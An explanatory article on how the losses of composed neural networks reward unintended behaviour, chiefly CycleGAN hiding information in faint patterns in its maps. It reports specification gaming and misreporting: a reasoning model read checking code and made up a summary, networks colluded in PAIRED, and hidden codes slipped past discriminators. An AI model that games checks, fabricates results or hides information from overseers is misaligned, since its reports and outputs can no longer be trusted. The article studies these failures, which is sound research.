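# Unintended solutions in compositions of neural networks: when the loss function rewards the wrong behaviour

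## What is a composition of neural networks, and what does its loss function leave open?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training searches for values of those numbers that make the function useful. Many AI systems contain more than one network. For example, one network may turn an aerial photograph into a street map and another may turn the map back into a photograph, or one may write an answer that another grades. A *composition of neural networks* is two or more networks joined so that the output of one is the input of another, with a measure of error, the *loss*, computed on the joined system. Each network is a *component*, and whatever one component passes to the next (an image, a text, a list of numbers) is an *intermediate output*.

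Designers choose a loss function expecting a certain behaviour, the *intended solution*, to lower it. Other behaviours, or *shortcuts*, often lower it too. Single networks also have shortcuts, but in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) reported one that required two networks. CycleGAN, a system for translating images, lowered its loss by hiding information in the pictures it produced. Their paper ends with a general warning that "caution is necessary when designing loss functions that involve compositions of neural networks".

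### Networks, losses and gradients

A network $f$ takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output $f(x)$. The output depends on the network's *weights*, a long list of numbers written $\theta$. A loss function $L$ measures the network's performance on the training data with one number, where lower is better. In the simplest setting, every training input comes with a correct answer $y$, and the loss is the average of a penalty $\ell(f(x), y)$ over the training pairs. For a network that predicts house prices, the penalty might be the squared difference between the predicted price and the real one.

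*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Each step moves all the weights a short distance the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The designers' purpose affects training only through the loss $L$. After many thousands of steps, the weights settle roughly where no small change would lower the loss further. A large network has a great many such places, and which one it reaches depends on the starting weights, which engineers draw at random, and on details such as the order of the training data.

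An engineer can apply the same calculus to inputs by holding the weights fixed, computing how the output changes with each pixel, and adjusting the pixels instead. Very small changes, often invisible to a person, can make a network give a completely different output. An input altered in this way is called an *adversarial example*. In a composition, one network supplies another's inputs, so training can produce adversarial examples even if nobody intended it.

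### Joining two networks

Call the components $f$ and $g$. The first produces the intermediate output $z = f(x)$, and the second turns it into the end result $g(z)$. The total loss is usually a sum:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \dots + \lambda_n L_n$$

Each $L_i$ is a *loss term*, and the designers set its weight $\lambda_i$ by hand. Some terms depend on $z$ directly, such as a penalty when $z$ does not look like a map. Others depend only on the end result, such as the difference between the restored photograph and the original. The second kind constrains $z$ very loosely, because any $z$ from which $g$ can produce the right result satisfies it.

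To train $f$ on an end-result term, the gradient has to travel back through $g$. The chain rule of calculus gives it as a product:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{end}}}{\partial \theta_f} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{end}}}{\partial g} \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_f}$$

From left to right, the factors measure how the loss changes with the end result, how the end result changes with $z$, and how $z$ changes with the weights of $f$. *Backpropagation* computes this product efficiently. The middle factor matters most here. Training moves the weights of $f$ in whatever direction lowers the loss given the current sensitivities of $g$, including sensitivities to details of $z$ that no person would notice. Someone constructing an adversarial example against $g$ uses the same factor.

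In *joint training*, engineers update the weights of both components to lower the shared loss. They can also freeze $g$, keeping its weights fixed while training $f$. The gradient still passes through the *frozen network* into $f$, so $f$ can still adapt to $g$.

When $f$ outputs text, the chain of derivatives breaks because no word is a slightly altered version of another. Engineers then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the system samples outputs, each output receives a score, and training raises the probability of outputs that scored well. The score, or *reward*, is a loss with its sign reversed. Training still moves $f$ towards outputs that $g$ scores highly, but it does so by trial and error.

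### Four arrangements

The components of a composition can work together on one task. In an *autoencoder*, an encoder compresses a photograph into a short list of numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the photograph from that list. Joint training updates both to reduce a single reconstruction error, so any way of passing information from the encoder to the decoder that improves the reconstruction lowers the loss.

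They can be opponents. In a *generative adversarial network*, a generator $f$ makes images from random numbers $x$, and a discriminator $g$ outputs the probability that an image is real. With $r$ standing for real images, both components train on the same quantity:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_r[\log g(r)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - g(f(x)))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it. CycleGAN combines the two arrangements: two translators are trained together, each against its own discriminator.

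A component can also train against a frozen *scorer*, a network whose output serves as its loss or reward. Image systems often use a "perceptual loss", which compares two pictures by the internal responses of an already trained recognition network instead of pixel by pixel. In language systems the usual scorer is a *reward model*, trained on people's rankings of texts to predict which text they would prefer. Designers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and they measure the drift by the *KL divergence*:

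$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the new model gives to a text $t$, and $q(t)$ is the probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal for every text, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to texts that the starting model would rarely produce. Training maximises the average score minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the designers choose $\beta$.

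Finally, one component can provide information about another. For example, a small network might take a large language model's internal activity as input and indicate whether the model represents a given sentence as true. The designers can check its outputs only for sentences they know to be true or false, but they want to use it for sentences whose truth they don't know.

### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

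The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, about monetary policy. In the original wording, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a regularity that shows up in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Steele (1999), in *WHAT IS GOODHART'S LAW?*, stresses a point that the popular version omits, which is that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. The same point applies well to reward models, whose scores may track human judgement closely on ordinary text because nobody wrote that text to raise the score. Goodhart has since applied the law to machine learning himself in Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), *GOODHART'S LAW AND MACHINE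 LEARNING*, which analyses prediction rules that are fitted to clean data but whose inputs people later manipulate at a known cost.

The corresponding behaviour is called specification gaming, or often reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases by 2020, and researchers have since found more in language models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models released mostly in 2025 in eight settings. Every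 model gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. In one setting, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and the answers were checked only for format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and made up a summary. In four pairs of models with public weights, the version trained further by reinforcement learning to reason gamed its specification 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. Greater ability may account for part of that rise, since the earlier versions sometimes could not get far enough into a task to exploit it.

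### What composition adds

The rule that rewarded the Lego robot stayed the same however the robot behaved, but in joint training both networks change. Suppose $f$ happens to leave a faint trace of its input in $z$, and $g$ happens to respond to it slightly. Gradient descent then strengthens both the trace and the response, because each makes the other more useful. Chu and colleagues describe one of CycleGAN's networks as in effect "cooperating" in an attack on itself.

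Mutual adaptation can also lead networks to cooperate when they were meant to compete. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes a case involving PAIRED, a method that trains a game-playing agent on automatically generated levels. One network generates the levels, and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. The generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which should produce levels that are hard but solvable. The antagonist trains to widen the same gap and the protagonist to narrow it. The researchers tried this on a robot-control problem in which the generator applied physical forces to the agents. The generator applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easy for the antagonist, so the gap grew and the training failed. It is unclear how the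 generator told the two apart, but they may have begun to visit different situations, which would have identified them.

Composition also matters because people use the intermediate output $z$. A driver may read the map, a doctor may rely on the image region that a first network selected for a second to classify, and an engineer may reuse an autoencoder's code for another task. When a Lego robot flips a block, anyone who looks at the result sees the failure. But a composition can produce a flawless end result even when $z$ is useless or misleading, and testing that result will not reveal the problem.

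### Indifferent losses and losses that favour the shortcut

A loss can fail to lead to the intended solution in two ways. An *indifferent loss* has the same value for the shortcut and the intended solution, so something other than the loss determines which one is learned. A *loss that favours the shortcut* is lower for the shortcut than for the intended solution.

A composition of two one-parameter networks shows what the loss function can leave open. Let $f$ multiply its input $x$ by a number $a$ to give $z$, and let $g$ multiply $z$ by $b$, with the loss $(abx - x)^2$. The designers want $z$ to be a readable copy of $x$, so the intended solution is $a = b = 1$, where the loss is zero. The loss is also zero at $a = 0.001$ and $b = 1000$, where $z$ is a thousandth of $x$ and $g$ scales it back up exactly. Every pair with $ab = 1$ has zero loss, and the starting weights determine which pair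 training reaches, because gradient descent with very small steps leaves $a^2 - b^2$ unchanged. Training that starts from $a = b = 0.5$ ends at the intended solution, while training that starts from $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$ ends near $a = 0.49$ and $b = 2.06$.

Someone might add a loss term $\lambda z^2$ to keep the numbers in $z$ small. The intended solution then has a loss of $\lambda x^2$, and the faint shortcut has a millionth of that. The loss now favours the shortcut, and longer training shrinks $z$ further.

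Exact ties are rare in real systems, and a loss counts as indifferent between solutions when the difference in their loss is too small to steer training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, draw a closely related distinction for single networks. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on data like the training data. They trained networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks did equally well on ordinary held-out data, but in every application they behaved differently under tests designed to probe what they had learned. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) likewise treats the degree of underspecification as an indication of how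 much arbitrary and random factors affect the outcome.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, in which the best-scoring predictor must rely on the wrong feature. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information that the picture of the skin might lack, so a network that ignored them would have had a higher error.

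Retraining with new seeds is therefore a first test of whether the loss favours the shortcut or is indifferent between it and the intended solution. If the fault appears with some seeds and not others, the loss is probably indifferent. If it appears with every seed, the loss may favour the shortcut, or gradient descent may reach the shortcut more easily than an equally good intended solution. Designers have to change a loss that favours the shortcut, but when both solutions score equally well, they can steer training towards the intended one without giving up performance on the loss.

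The catalogue contains both kinds. Dharna and colleagues drew on the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 of their 26 accounts are newly documented, told by the people involved. The accounts vary widely, but they can't be used to estimate how often such things happen, because researchers remember what surprised them. Most concern a single system and a score that people wrote, but at least six, including PAIRED and CycleGAN, involve compositions.

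PAIRED's loss favoured collusion because collusion widened the gap that counted as reward. Training also favoured a shortcut when a team at OpenAI rewarded a language model for text that a scorer rated as positive in sentiment. The model steered its stories to a wedding party, whatever the opening. Paul Christiano, who was on the team, suggested that a weak predictor of sentiment is more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to play the shooting game Doom inside a network that imitated the game. The controller found ways of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from ever firing, an advantage that did not exist in the real game. Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, turned up prompts that led the scorer to label safe responses as unsafe.

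ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, looks more like a case where the objective doesn't distinguish intended from unintended solutions. One language model wrote puzzles to exercise particular skills, a second labelled the skills each puzzle needed, and the system tried to fill an archive with every combination of skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began simple programs with comments that falsely listed skills such as tree traversal, and the second copied those skills into its labels. A mislabelled puzzle filled the same slot in the archive as a real tree-traversal puzzle and was easier to write. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments, so that the labelling model received only the code.

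## How did CycleGAN meet its loss by hiding information?

Image translation means redrawing a picture in another style while keeping what it depicts, for example turning an aerial photograph into a street map. The direct way to train a network to do this is with pairs of matching images. The network receives a photograph, produces a map, and is penalized for every pixel that differs from the real map of the same streets. For many tasks, pairs are expensive or don't exist, because nobody can photograph a zebra in the same pose and field as a given horse. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two separate collections, such as a thousand photographs and a thousand maps, and no information about which photograph belongs with which map.

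CycleGAN is still in use. *Virtual staining for 3D X-ray histology of bone implants* (2025) describes it as the most widely adopted unsupervised approach in virtual staining, where a network takes an image of tissue and shows how the tissue would look if a laboratory dyed it. People study the translated image, so it matters how far the loss controls its contents.

### What each part of the loss was for

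CycleGAN trains four networks together. In the notation of Chu and colleagues, $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map and $G$ turns a map $y$ into a photograph (Zhu and colleagues use the two letters the other way round). A discriminator $D_Y$ learns to tell real maps from those that $F$ produces, and $D_X$ does the same for photographs. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_Y) + L_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_X) + \lambda \left( \mathbb{E}_x \|GFx - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_y \|FGy - y\|_1 \right)$$

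Here $GFx$ means $G(F(x))$, a photograph translated into a map and back. The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ sums the absolute pixel differences between two images. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda = 10$ in all their experiments.

The first two terms are adversarial, and they should make the output of $F$ look like a map and the output of $G$ look like a photograph. They don't ensure that each output matches its input, because a network could pair photographs with maps at random and the maps as a collection would still look right. In practice, training on the adversarial terms alone often ends in a worse state, in which every input gives the same output. Zhu and colleagues saw this when they translated street photographs into label maps, which colour each pixel by the kind of object it shows. The repeated label map still had 53% of the pixels right, against 58% for the full CycleGAN. Averaged over the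 kinds of object, the accuracies were 11% and 22%.

The last two terms, the *cycle-consistency loss*, are meant to tie each output to its input. Zhu and colleagues compare them to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should return the original sentence. If $F$ gave every photograph the same map, $G$ could not restore each photograph from it, and the penalty would be large. According to Chu and colleagues, the hope was that information about the photograph would pass into the map as meaningful features such as streets, parks and buildings. But the term compares only $GFx$ with $x$, so information in any form that $G$ can use will satisfy it.

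Zhu and colleagues had already seen some effects of that freedom. Their system sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, which doesn't raise the loss if the other translator swaps them back. It also tended to turn Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, which they explain may be equally valid under the adversarial and cycle terms. To discourage such colour changes, they added a term for paintings that penalises a translator for altering an image already in the target style.

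They also pointed out that each round trip is an autoencoder whose code must look like an image from the other collection. In a short passage on reconstruction quality, they noted that the restored images were often close to the originals "even in cases where one domain represents significantly more diverse information", such as maps and aerial photographs. A street map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so an accurate reconstruction needed some other source of information.

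### The dots on the roof

In a 2017 workshop paper, Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs, or passes through the training images. They then gave it a photograph it had not been trained on, which showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof looked solid grey in the map that $F$ produced, but the dots reappeared in the same places in the photograph that $G$ made from that map.

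Since the photograph was new, $G$ could not have memorised the roof during training, so the dots had to come from the map. Chu and colleagues saw the same thing with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with CycleGANs trained on other data.

Areas of the generated map that looked plain showed a surprising amount of variation between pixels when magnified. Adaptive histogram equalisation, which stretches the contrast around each pixel, amplified this variation. Compared with a real map from the training data processed the same way, the generated map contained an extra fine-grained pattern, even in regions that look empty to the naked eye.

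### Disturbing the signal

A visible pattern might be a harmless by-product, so Chu and colleagues tested whether $G$ depended on it. They added random noise $z$ to the generated map, translated the noisy map back into a photograph, and measured how far the result had moved:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z} \, \| G(Fx + z) - GFx \|_1$$

This $V$ is not the quantity that generative adversarial networks train on. They averaged across 50 aerial photographs and varied the noise's amplitude $\epsilon$, which is its standard deviation, and its spatial correlation $\sigma$, which sets how smoothly it varies across the image. With a low $\sigma$, every pixel changes independently, like static on a television, and with a high $\sigma$, neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together.

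$V$ came close to its maximum at $\epsilon = 3/256$, a change of three brightness levels out of 256. If $G$ neither amplified nor dampened the noise, $V$ would be roughly equal to $\epsilon$. A person could not see the difference in the map, but the photograph made from it changed drastically. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that shrinks files by discarding fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

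Smooth noise had little effect, and $V$ fell quickly to its minimum once $\sigma$ reached 2. Chu and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the photograph is encoded in a faint signal that varies from one pixel to the next (low amplitude and high frequency). $G$ is fairly insensitive to smoother content, including what a person would call the map.

### Two extra trees

To see how the signal represents things, Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph $x$. They did this twice, in different places, and obtained two altered photographs $x'$ and $x''$. Subtracting the original map from the new ones isolates what $F$ changed to record each tree:

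$$\Delta' = Fx' - Fx, \qquad \Delta'' = Fx'' - Fx$$

They then added both differences to the original map and gave the sum to $G$. The resulting photograph had both trees in it and no unexpected artefacts, although neither edited photograph had contained more than one of them. This is how a function behaves when its input changes only slightly, because small changes then have effects that simply add up:

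$$G(Fx + \Delta' + \Delta'') \approx GFx + dG\,\Delta' + dG\,\Delta''$$

Here $dG$ is the derivative of $G$ at the map $Fx$. Chu and colleagues checked the approximation by scaling each difference up and down, and the output changed roughly in proportion.

Adding one tree altered the map far beyond the tree's location, so the signal is spread over the image. But $G$ still drew the tree when they erased the distant changes and kept the nearby ones, so the distant changes weren't necessary. When they added $\Delta'$ to the map of a different photograph, a tree did not always appear, and the result sometimes had artefacts. This means that no one pattern always encodes a tree. That fits the equation, since $dG$ depends on the map at which it is computed.

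### A map for any photograph

In the last experiment, Chu and colleagues left $F$ out altogether. They chose a target photograph $x^*$, held the weights of $G$ fixed, and searched for a map that $G$ would turn into that target:

$$y^* = \arg\min_y \| Gy - x^* \|$$

The search started from a real-looking map $y_0$ and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent. It succeeded from virtually any starting map, and the resulting map $y^*$ was visually indistinguishable from $y_0$. Invisible changes to two quite different maps could therefore make $G$ produce the same aerial photograph from both. This is stronger evidence than the noise test that $G$'s output depends little on the visible streets, because $G$ still produced the chosen photograph when the streets didn't match it.

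The procedure is a standard way of making adversarial examples, and Chu and colleagues noticed how closely it resembles CycleGAN's own training. The cycle term asks for

$$\arg\min_{F,G} \| GFx - x \|$$

In the search, the engineer adjusts the pixels of one map until $G$ returns a chosen photograph. Training works similarly, but gradient descent adjusts the weights of $F$ until $F$ turns each photograph into a map from which $G$ returns that photograph. Chu and colleagues therefore describe training as a continual adversarial attack on $G$, with $F$ generating the adversarial examples. Because plain gradient descent finds such maps easily, they consider it "nearly certain" that training leads $F$ to produce them too.

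An ordinary attack targets a fixed network, but $G$ is also learning. The change needed to turn $y_0$ into a convincing $y^*$ became smaller as training went on, and Chu and colleagues infer from this that $G$ learns to make the attack easier. They also contrast CycleGAN with variational autoencoders, which add noise to their code during training. Earlier researchers had attacked those in the same way and needed visible changes.

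The evidence for cooperation is weaker than the evidence for the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues give no figures for the shrinking change, and they don't compare $G$ with a translator trained on the adversarial terms alone, which might also have become more sensitive over time. Their interpretation is still plausible, because the loss doesn't penalise $G$ for amplifying faint detail.

### Other systems, and the cost to the translation

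Chu and colleagues studied one architecture, while Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, looked for the same behaviour in three translation systems, CycleGAN, UNIT and MUNIT. UNIT converts both kinds of image into a shared code. MUNIT separates an image's content from its style, and the researchers added an explicit cycle term to it because it translated better with one.

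Nobody can cleanly separate the hidden signal from the map that carries it, so researchers tested for it indirectly. Real maps use a small palette of colours. The researchers replaced every pixel of a generated map with the nearest palette colour, which removes faint variation but keeps the streets, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On the aerial photographs, the error rose by about 22 points for CycleGAN, 20 for UNIT and 21 for MUNIT. On video game frames, which the systems had to translate into label maps, it rose by 27 points for CycleGAN. For the other two, the rise was small and varied so much between images that the result is largely inconclusive, though both systems were very sensitive to noise.

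The cycle loss can fail to detect wrong labels. In one of the game frames, CycleGAN labelled a car as partly building and partly tree, then restored the car perfectly from those labels.

CycleGAN's maps still looked more convincing than those of rival methods. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, people asked to pick the real map from a pair chose CycleGAN's in 23% of trials and those of four rival methods in less than 3%. Bashkirova and colleagues measured accuracy as well as appearance. On the aerial photographs, CycleGAN's maps had an average accuracy of 0.23 across the different kinds of map region, compared with 0.30 for a system trained on matching pairs. Adding noise to the maps during training to disrupt the hidden signal raised CycleGAN's accuracy to 0.24. On the game frames, the corresponding figures were 0.23, 0.40 and 0.24. The gap between CycleGAN and the system trained on pairs is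 therefore probably due mostly to the lack of pairs, and only in small part to the hidden signal.

Dharna and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that $F$ satisfies the cycle requirement without learning the intended translation. CycleGAN learned a mediocre translation, and the cycle term, which was meant to improve it, helped much less than the low reconstruction error suggests.

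### Why the discriminator did not prevent it

The discriminator $D_Y$ should reject anything that doesn't look like a real map, and real maps don't contain this pattern. Why did the pattern survive?

Bashkirova and colleagues point out that the discriminator receives real maps of some places and generated maps of others, but never both for the same place. It therefore has to learn what maps in general look like, down to individual brightness levels, which is much harder than comparing two versions of one map.

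Another possible reason is that discriminators are poor at detecting fine detail. *SSD-GAN* (2020) argues that they lose it because their layers repeatedly shrink the image and average neighbouring pixels. But *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) found that discriminators are sensitive to high frequencies and even use them as a shortcut for spotting fakes. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) offers a way to reconcile the two results. The discriminators it tested were not generally worse at high frequencies, but they guided the generator better where the signal was strong. CycleGAN's hidden signal is both high in frequency and very faint, so on this account its faintness would matter more than its frequency. However, these experiments mostly concern networks that generate images from random numbers, and someone would have to repeat them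 on CycleGAN to be sure.

The weights in the loss suggest that $F$ might still have hidden information even if the discriminator could detect it perfectly. Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms in the adversarial terms with squared errors, so $F$'s adversarial loss is $(D_Y(Fx) - 1)^2$. This is about 0.25 if the discriminator can't tell real from fake and outputs about 0.5, and about 1 if it detects the fake and outputs about 0. Detection therefore adds at most about 0.75 to the loss. The cycle term has a weight of 10, so reducing the average pixel error by 0.075 fully offsets this. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the error is averaged over pixels, as is usual in such code, 0.075 is about ten brightness levels out of 256. If $G$ had to produce the colour of every roof and the place of every tree without hidden information, its reconstruction could easily be off by more than that.

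The discriminator does affect the form of the signal. A pattern it can detect raises the loss, and a fainter one raises it less, so training pushes the information into the patterns the discriminator detects least well. People are also bad at noticing these patterns, so the maps looked clean to the researchers too.

### A flaw, a necessity or a small case of misalignment

Press coverage a year later focused on deceit. UnHerd (2019) quotes a TechCrunch headline about a "clever AI" that hid data from its creator in order to cheat, but agrees with Devin Coldewey's article beneath it that computers do exactly what they are asked. UnHerd adds that the system found the trick by generating a vast number of candidate solutions and discarding those that failed, which makes the result sound like luck. Gradient descent doesn't discard candidates, but steers $F$ towards encoding useful information in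 faint detail as long as $G$ responds to such detail at all. UnHerd also says the researchers only later tried turning the map back into a photograph, but that step was part of the loss from the beginning.

Among researchers, the disagreement is about whether anything went wrong in the training itself. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *StegoGAN*, write that many people see the hiding as a quirky flaw of optimisation that a little noise or blur will fix. They disagree. Some things in one collection have no counterpart in the other, such as the place names printed on maps, which nobody can see from the air. If CycleGAN has to turn a map with names into a photograph and back, they argue, hiding the names in the photograph is the only way to restore them. (Here the photograph carries the hidden signal, so the hiding can go in either direction.)

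If two different photographs give exactly the same map, $G$ must return the same picture for both, so at least one reconstruction will be wrong. A perfect cycle score therefore requires a different map for every photograph, but an ordinary map leaves out the details that distinguish similar photographs. Chu and colleagues made the same point in 2017, and called the strategy of hiding information "not as surprising as it seems at first glance". Training doesn't have to reach a perfect score, though. $F$ could draw an ordinary map and $G$ could guess at the roofs, which would leave the cycle term above zero. Training doesn't stay there because the total loss is lower when the map carries extra information, and better optimisation would only find this shortcut more reliably.

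The impossibility argument doesn't cover one result from Bashkirova and colleagues. They trained CycleGAN to translate between two computer-generated actors performing the same actions against the same background. One actor's pose determines the correct picture of the other, so a correct translation loses no information. To their surprise, the reconstructions were again far more sensitive to noise than those of a CycleGAN trained with noise (6.5 against 1.1 on their scale). The noise-trained version also translated better, with an error of 22 instead of 33. Sensitivity to noise is indirect evidence of hiding, since a translator can be fragile without any message in its input. But if the signal was there, CycleGAN can hide information even when it doesn't need to. A correct translation without a hidden code could in principle have had the same cycle loss, and gradient descent would have reached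 the hidden code because it was easier to learn than the relation between the two bodies.

Dharna and colleagues class the case as collusion, alongside PAIRED, in which one network made a task easy for its partner. The comparison fits $F$ and $G$ because training adjusts both to lower the same cycle loss, and they develop a private code that gets past the discriminators. It explains less well what went wrong. PAIRED's designers needed the level generator to treat both players alike, whereas CycleGAN's designers wanted $F$ and $G$ to work together, and only the way they did so was wrong.

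People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, interpret the case most broadly. *Steganography and the CycleGAN*, a talk given at the Virtual AI Safety Camp in 2022, presents it as an "alignment failure case study", a simple, well-documented example of a system that does what its objective rewards and not what its designers wanted. The case is a useful illustration because the networks are small, the loss fits on one line, and anyone can rerun the experiment. But it involves nothing that resembles a plan, and the harm was slight, so it is weak evidence about systems that could foresee how people would react to them. A note added after the talk raises the question of how much the discriminator contributed to the failure, which the speaker had at first attributed mainly to the cycle loss.

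The talk also suggests looking for similar failures in other training tasks that are impossible without cheating. This approach would have found the problems with the maps and the place names, but not the one with the two actors, where an honest solution was available and training seems not to have settled on it.

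## Why do such losses have solutions nobody intended?

Hiding roof patterns in its maps lowered CycleGAN's loss. This doesn't explain the code it probably hid when it translated between two computer-generated actors, because there the loss permitted a hidden code without requiring one. The composition with two weights shows that a loss can permit a solution that training has no tendency to reach.

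### A composition with two weights

In that composition, $f$ multiplies $x$ by $a$ to give $z$ and $g$ multiplies $z$ by $b$, so the loss is

$$L = (abx - x)^2 = (ab - 1)^2 x^2$$

The loss is zero whenever $ab = 1$. For example, with $a = 0.01$ and $b = 100$, an input of 50 becomes $z = 0.5$, and $g$ multiplies it by 100 to recover exactly 50. If these numbers were brightness levels out of 256, a person looking at $z$ would see nothing.

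The gradient explains why very small training steps leave $a^2 - b^2$ unchanged:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2(ab-1)\,b\,x^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2(ab-1)\,a\,x^2$$

Multiplying the left-hand entry by $a$ gives the same quantity as multiplying the right-hand entry by $b$. Very small steps therefore change $a^2$ and $b^2$ by equal amounts, so the difference $a^2 - b^2$ stays almost constant during training. At $a = 0.01$ and $b = 100$ this difference is about −10,000, so $b$ must have been at least about 100 from the start. Engineers normally start with small weights, and from small positive weights training ends near $a = b = 1$.

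Larger steps make the extreme pairs even harder to reach. At a solution, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction is $2x^2(a^2 + b^2)$, and gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle there only if $\eta x^2 (a^2 + b^2) < 1$. With $x = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, it can't settle on any pair with $b > 10$. Solutions with a nearly invisible $z$ exist, but training on this loss alone doesn't tend to produce them.

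CycleGAN also has adversarial terms, which require the outputs, taken together, to resemble real data. A similar requirement here would be that the values of $z$ have the same distribution as some target data. Suppose that the inputs and the targets both follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same width. Then $a$ has to be 1 or −1, which excludes the faint copy. But $a = b = -1$ still has zero loss. Every value of $z$ is then the negative of the correct one, but $g$ restores the original input, and the distribution of $z$ still matches the target because the bell curve is symmetric about zero.

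### Rearrangements that leave the loss at zero

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, proved that the exact solutions of the CycleGAN loss differ from one another only by *automorphisms*, which are reversible rearrangements of the data that leave every group of images as probable as before. For example, swapping each number for its negative is an automorphism of a bell curve centred on zero.

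Let $F$ translate photographs into maps and $G$ translate maps into photographs, and suppose that both the adversarial and the cycle terms are at their minimum of zero. Take any automorphism $\varphi$ of the photographs and build a new pair of translators:

$$F' = F \circ \varphi, \qquad G' = \varphi^{-1} \circ G$$

$F'$ exchanges the photograph for another one and translates that. Because $\varphi$ leaves the frequencies alone, the maps as a collection still look right. $G'$ translates back and then undoes the exchange:

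$$G'(F'(x)) = \varphi^{-1}(G(F(\varphi(x)))) = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x)) = x$$

The loss is still zero, and $F'$ draws the map of the wrong place.

Moriakov and colleagues also proved the converse. Given any two exact solutions, exactly one automorphism turns one into the other. It is $\varphi = G \circ F'$, which translates a photograph with the new translator and brings it back with the old one. In algebraic terms, the automorphisms act *freely and transitively* on the exact solutions, meaning that every automorphism except the one that does nothing turns a solution into a different one, and that any solution can be turned into any other. So if an exact solution exists, there are exactly as many as there are automorphisms, and they all have the same loss.

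For example, a domain might have three photographs, of a harbour, a forest and a stadium. There are six ways to pair them with their maps, and all six have zero loss if the photographs are equally common and so are the maps. One pairing is correct, three match only one place correctly, and two match none. If the harbour instead makes up half of the photographs and half of the maps, and the other two places make up a quarter each, $F$ has to give the harbour its own map to match the frequencies, so only the forest and the stadium can be swapped. If the shares are a half, a third and a sixth, only the correct pairing has zero loss.

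When all images are equally likely, the number of solutions grows very fast with the number of images. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding the One-to-one Mapping in CycleGAN via Optimal Transport*, point out that two sets of $n$ equally likely images can be paired one-to-one in $n!$ ways. They trained CycleGAN on two sets of 32 images, each showing one vertical line in a different position, which allows about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ pairings. The network matched the lines in no discernible order, and the matching changed when they changed the starting weights or the training settings.

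Real photographs vary continuously in lighting, size and position, so frequencies can't single out one translation. De Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019), in *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, proved that infinitely many exact solutions exist whenever both distributions are continuous. Their construction reshapes the distribution of photographs into a many-dimensional bell curve, rotates it, and reshapes the result into the distribution of maps. Rotation doesn't change the bell curve, so each angle gives another exact solution.

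Moriakov and colleagues showed that smooth rearrangements exist if an invertible image generator can produce the data from random noise that follows a bell curve. They take the success of such generators as a sign that natural images roughly meet this condition. Smoothness matters because a rearrangement might otherwise be too jagged for any network to learn.

### Symmetries in digits and brain scans

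Moriakov and colleagues then trained CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into itself. The natural solution was to leave every image unchanged. They used a separate classifier to label the digits before and after translation, and found that the network had learned to permute them, for example turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2. Their explanation is that a network may represent a digit's identity separately from the handwriting style, so any of the 3,628,800 permutations of the ten digits could serve as an automorphism.

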